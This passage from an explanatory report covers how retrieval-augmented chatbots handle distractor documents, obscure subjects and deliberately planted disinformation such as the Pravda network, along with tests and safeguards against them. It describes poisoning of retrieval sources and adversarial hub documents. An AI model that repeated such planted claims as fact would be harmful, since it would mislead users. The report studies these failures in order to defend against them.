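GPT-5 mini was the only model clearly harmed more by related documents than by unrelated ones, and the difference was clear only when Luo and colleagues combined results from the tests with two and four added documents. They ran each test once. They also counted refusals as wrong, so the results can't show whether the added documents caused confident errors or refusals.

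These findings apply to reserving one of five places for a less popular namesake. For a question about President George Washington, a page about the baseball player George Washington is a related document without the answer. Suppose 93% of questions that name "George Washington" are about the president, and the extra page lowers accuracy on those questions by 6 points. This would lower overall accuracy by 5.6 points. Even if the reserved place raised accuracy on the other 7% from 20% to 80%, it would add only 4.2 points.

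The actual loss in accuracy is probably smaller, because a list of five usually contains distractors already and the first one causes most of the drop. In the replication by Mazuryk and colleagues, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56% to 43% with one related distractor, to 40% with two and to 38% with four. Reserving a place only when the question contains a detail that doesn't fit the president would avoid most of the remaining loss.

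### When the obscure page is wrong

The examples so far assume that the page the retriever misses is accurate. For a famous subject, other pages can expose an error. If five pages each have an independent 10% chance of giving the wrong date, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than 1%. If an obscure subject has only one page, the risk stays at 10%. Pages often copy from one another, so extra pages offer less protection than this calculation suggests, but an obscure subject may have no extra pages.

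*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a retriever's preferences can be very bad for the generator. As in the harder test by Goyal and colleagues, one document in each of 250 pairs had the answer, and the other had the features that retrievers favour but no answer. Eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4–8.0% of pairs.

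When GPT-4o received the document containing the answer, it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. When it received the document that the retrievers ranked higher, which lacked the answer, its accuracy was slightly lower than with no document, because it sometimes declined to answer.

The researchers then added a plausible false answer to the preferred document. Retrievers chose this version over the true document in every pair. The paper reports that giving the generator the false version lowered performance by 34% compared with giving it no document.

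These pairs were deliberately extreme. Eight unrelated sentences surrounded the right answer, and the generator saw only one document at a time. But a short page that keeps repeating an obscure name has several of the features that the retrievers favoured. A correction that ranked pages higher for containing rare names would add to that page's advantage, whether or not its claims were true.

### Scarce coverage and planted claims

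Some people exploit this shortage of sources. Much of the public evidence concerns the Pravda network, which in early 2025 consisted of about 150 websites republishing material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) links this to an earlier warning from the American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than human readers.

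*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from 2025, disputes that explanation. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, repeated them in two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, almost entirely in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The audit concludes that chatbots cite these sites because they find little else, a situation known as a data void. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them as disinformation.

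The two explanations are compatible. If someone plants claims on subjects that nobody else covers, the resulting citations will also cluster on narrow questions. The audit is good evidence that the network hadn't changed chatbots' answers generally, but it can't rule out that someone was deliberately targeting those subjects. An article in Lawfare argues that both causes play a part.

Later tests suggest that coverage matters a great deal. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented it as true in 28% of those repeating answers (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian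 village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said yes without any caveat and sometimes said there was no evidence.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) had a more reassuring result. Six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and they debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left the claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. NPR didn't limit its questions to subjects without mainstream coverage, which may explain much of the difference from GDI's results, although the two tests also used different models and scoring. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that found more errors where reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones plentiful.

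The problem extends beyond the Pravda network. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the researchers drew 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. Miller reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the operation's aim and another 30.9% discussed its claims without flagging the source.

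A correction for popularity could make such results worse, because a low view count doesn't distinguish a page that readers have overlooked from one they have rightly ignored. The correction could also go wrong if it measured exposure page by page. NewsGuard estimates that the Pravda network published about 18,000 articles for each of its false claims. If a system boosted every page it had seldom shown, each of those articles could qualify, even though the claim itself was widespread. Grouping near-identical pages and measuring their exposure together would avoid that mistake.

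A correction might reduce the threat from attackers who plant hubs on purpose. Penalising pages with unusually broad exposure would push a planted hub down without changing the order of the other documents. However, in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) warn that general methods for reducing hubs offer limited protection against hubs aimed at a single subject, and they recommend combining those methods with explicit detection. In their tests, scanning each subject area separately found all the targeted hubs that a scan of the whole collection had missed.

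### Safeguards

Limiting sources by quality has had mixed results. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that screened sources using the company's ratings of 35,000 publishers. When a question or answer matched a known false claim, the system also gave the model NewsGuard's rebuttal. The system repeated none of the false claims in 30 test questions, while ten leading chatbots repeated them 20% of the time.

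NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the rebuttals. The test also gives little evidence about claims that nobody has debunked. Even for known claims, a true failure rate of up to about 10% could still produce 30 questions without a failure. The rebuttals may matter more than the ratings. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots check facts better when given carefully chosen evidence.

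GDI, which supplies lists of sites to exclude, tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers when the list was not used, and for one when it was. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, and the sample was too small to show a modest effect.

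For obscure facts, excluding known bad sites is safer than allowing only approved ones. A village's history society is unlikely to be among 35,000 rated publishers, and its page may be the only one with the answer.

A team could instead require a second independent source before the assistant states a claim as fact. Neither GDI nor NewsGuard tested this rule. It would have to count original sources rather than pages to work against a network that republishes the same story thousands of times. It would also make the assistant withhold many true answers about subjects with only one good page, which brings back the problem of excessive abstention. A less strict version would let the assistant report the claim with attribution. In GDI's test, Claude answered one question about Volnoye by attributing the claim to Russia's defence ministry and adding that it had found no independent confirmation.

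Another option is to limit how far a correction can move a page, much as clipping limits large propensity weights. If a page can rise by at most ten places, one that the retriever ranks 11th can reach the top five, but one that it ranks 40th can't. This keeps out pages with little connection to the question, but also some of the right ones. Experiments with randomised rankings support the idea indirectly, since mild shuffling reduced accuracy much less than heavy shuffling. The limit wouldn't help when the retriever already ranks a false page first, as in the pairs Fayyaz and colleagues built.

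There is stronger evidence for training the generator to resist distraction. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, half with one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and half with only distracting ones. On PopQA, its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 71.2% when the retrieved text contained the answer and from 8.7% to 21.6% when it didn't. Training on ordinary search results raised accuracy slightly more when the answer was present (to 73.2%) but less when it was missing (to 16.6%). The researchers counted only correct answers, so the model may still have guessed wrongly in many of the remaining cases.

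Whatever safeguards a team chooses, it needs to monitor common and obscure questions separately. In the example at the start of this section, the overall hit rate changes by only 0.7 points, even though it rises 20 points for obscure questions and falls 3 points for common ones. A random sample of about 1,200 questions for each version of the retriever would usually be enough to detect both changes. But if the correction raised the hit rate for obscure questions only from 40% to 45%, the team would need about 1,500 obscure questions for each version. Since obscure questions make up 10% of traffic, a random sample would need about 15,000 questions per version to include that many, so it would be less work to sample obscure questions deliberately.
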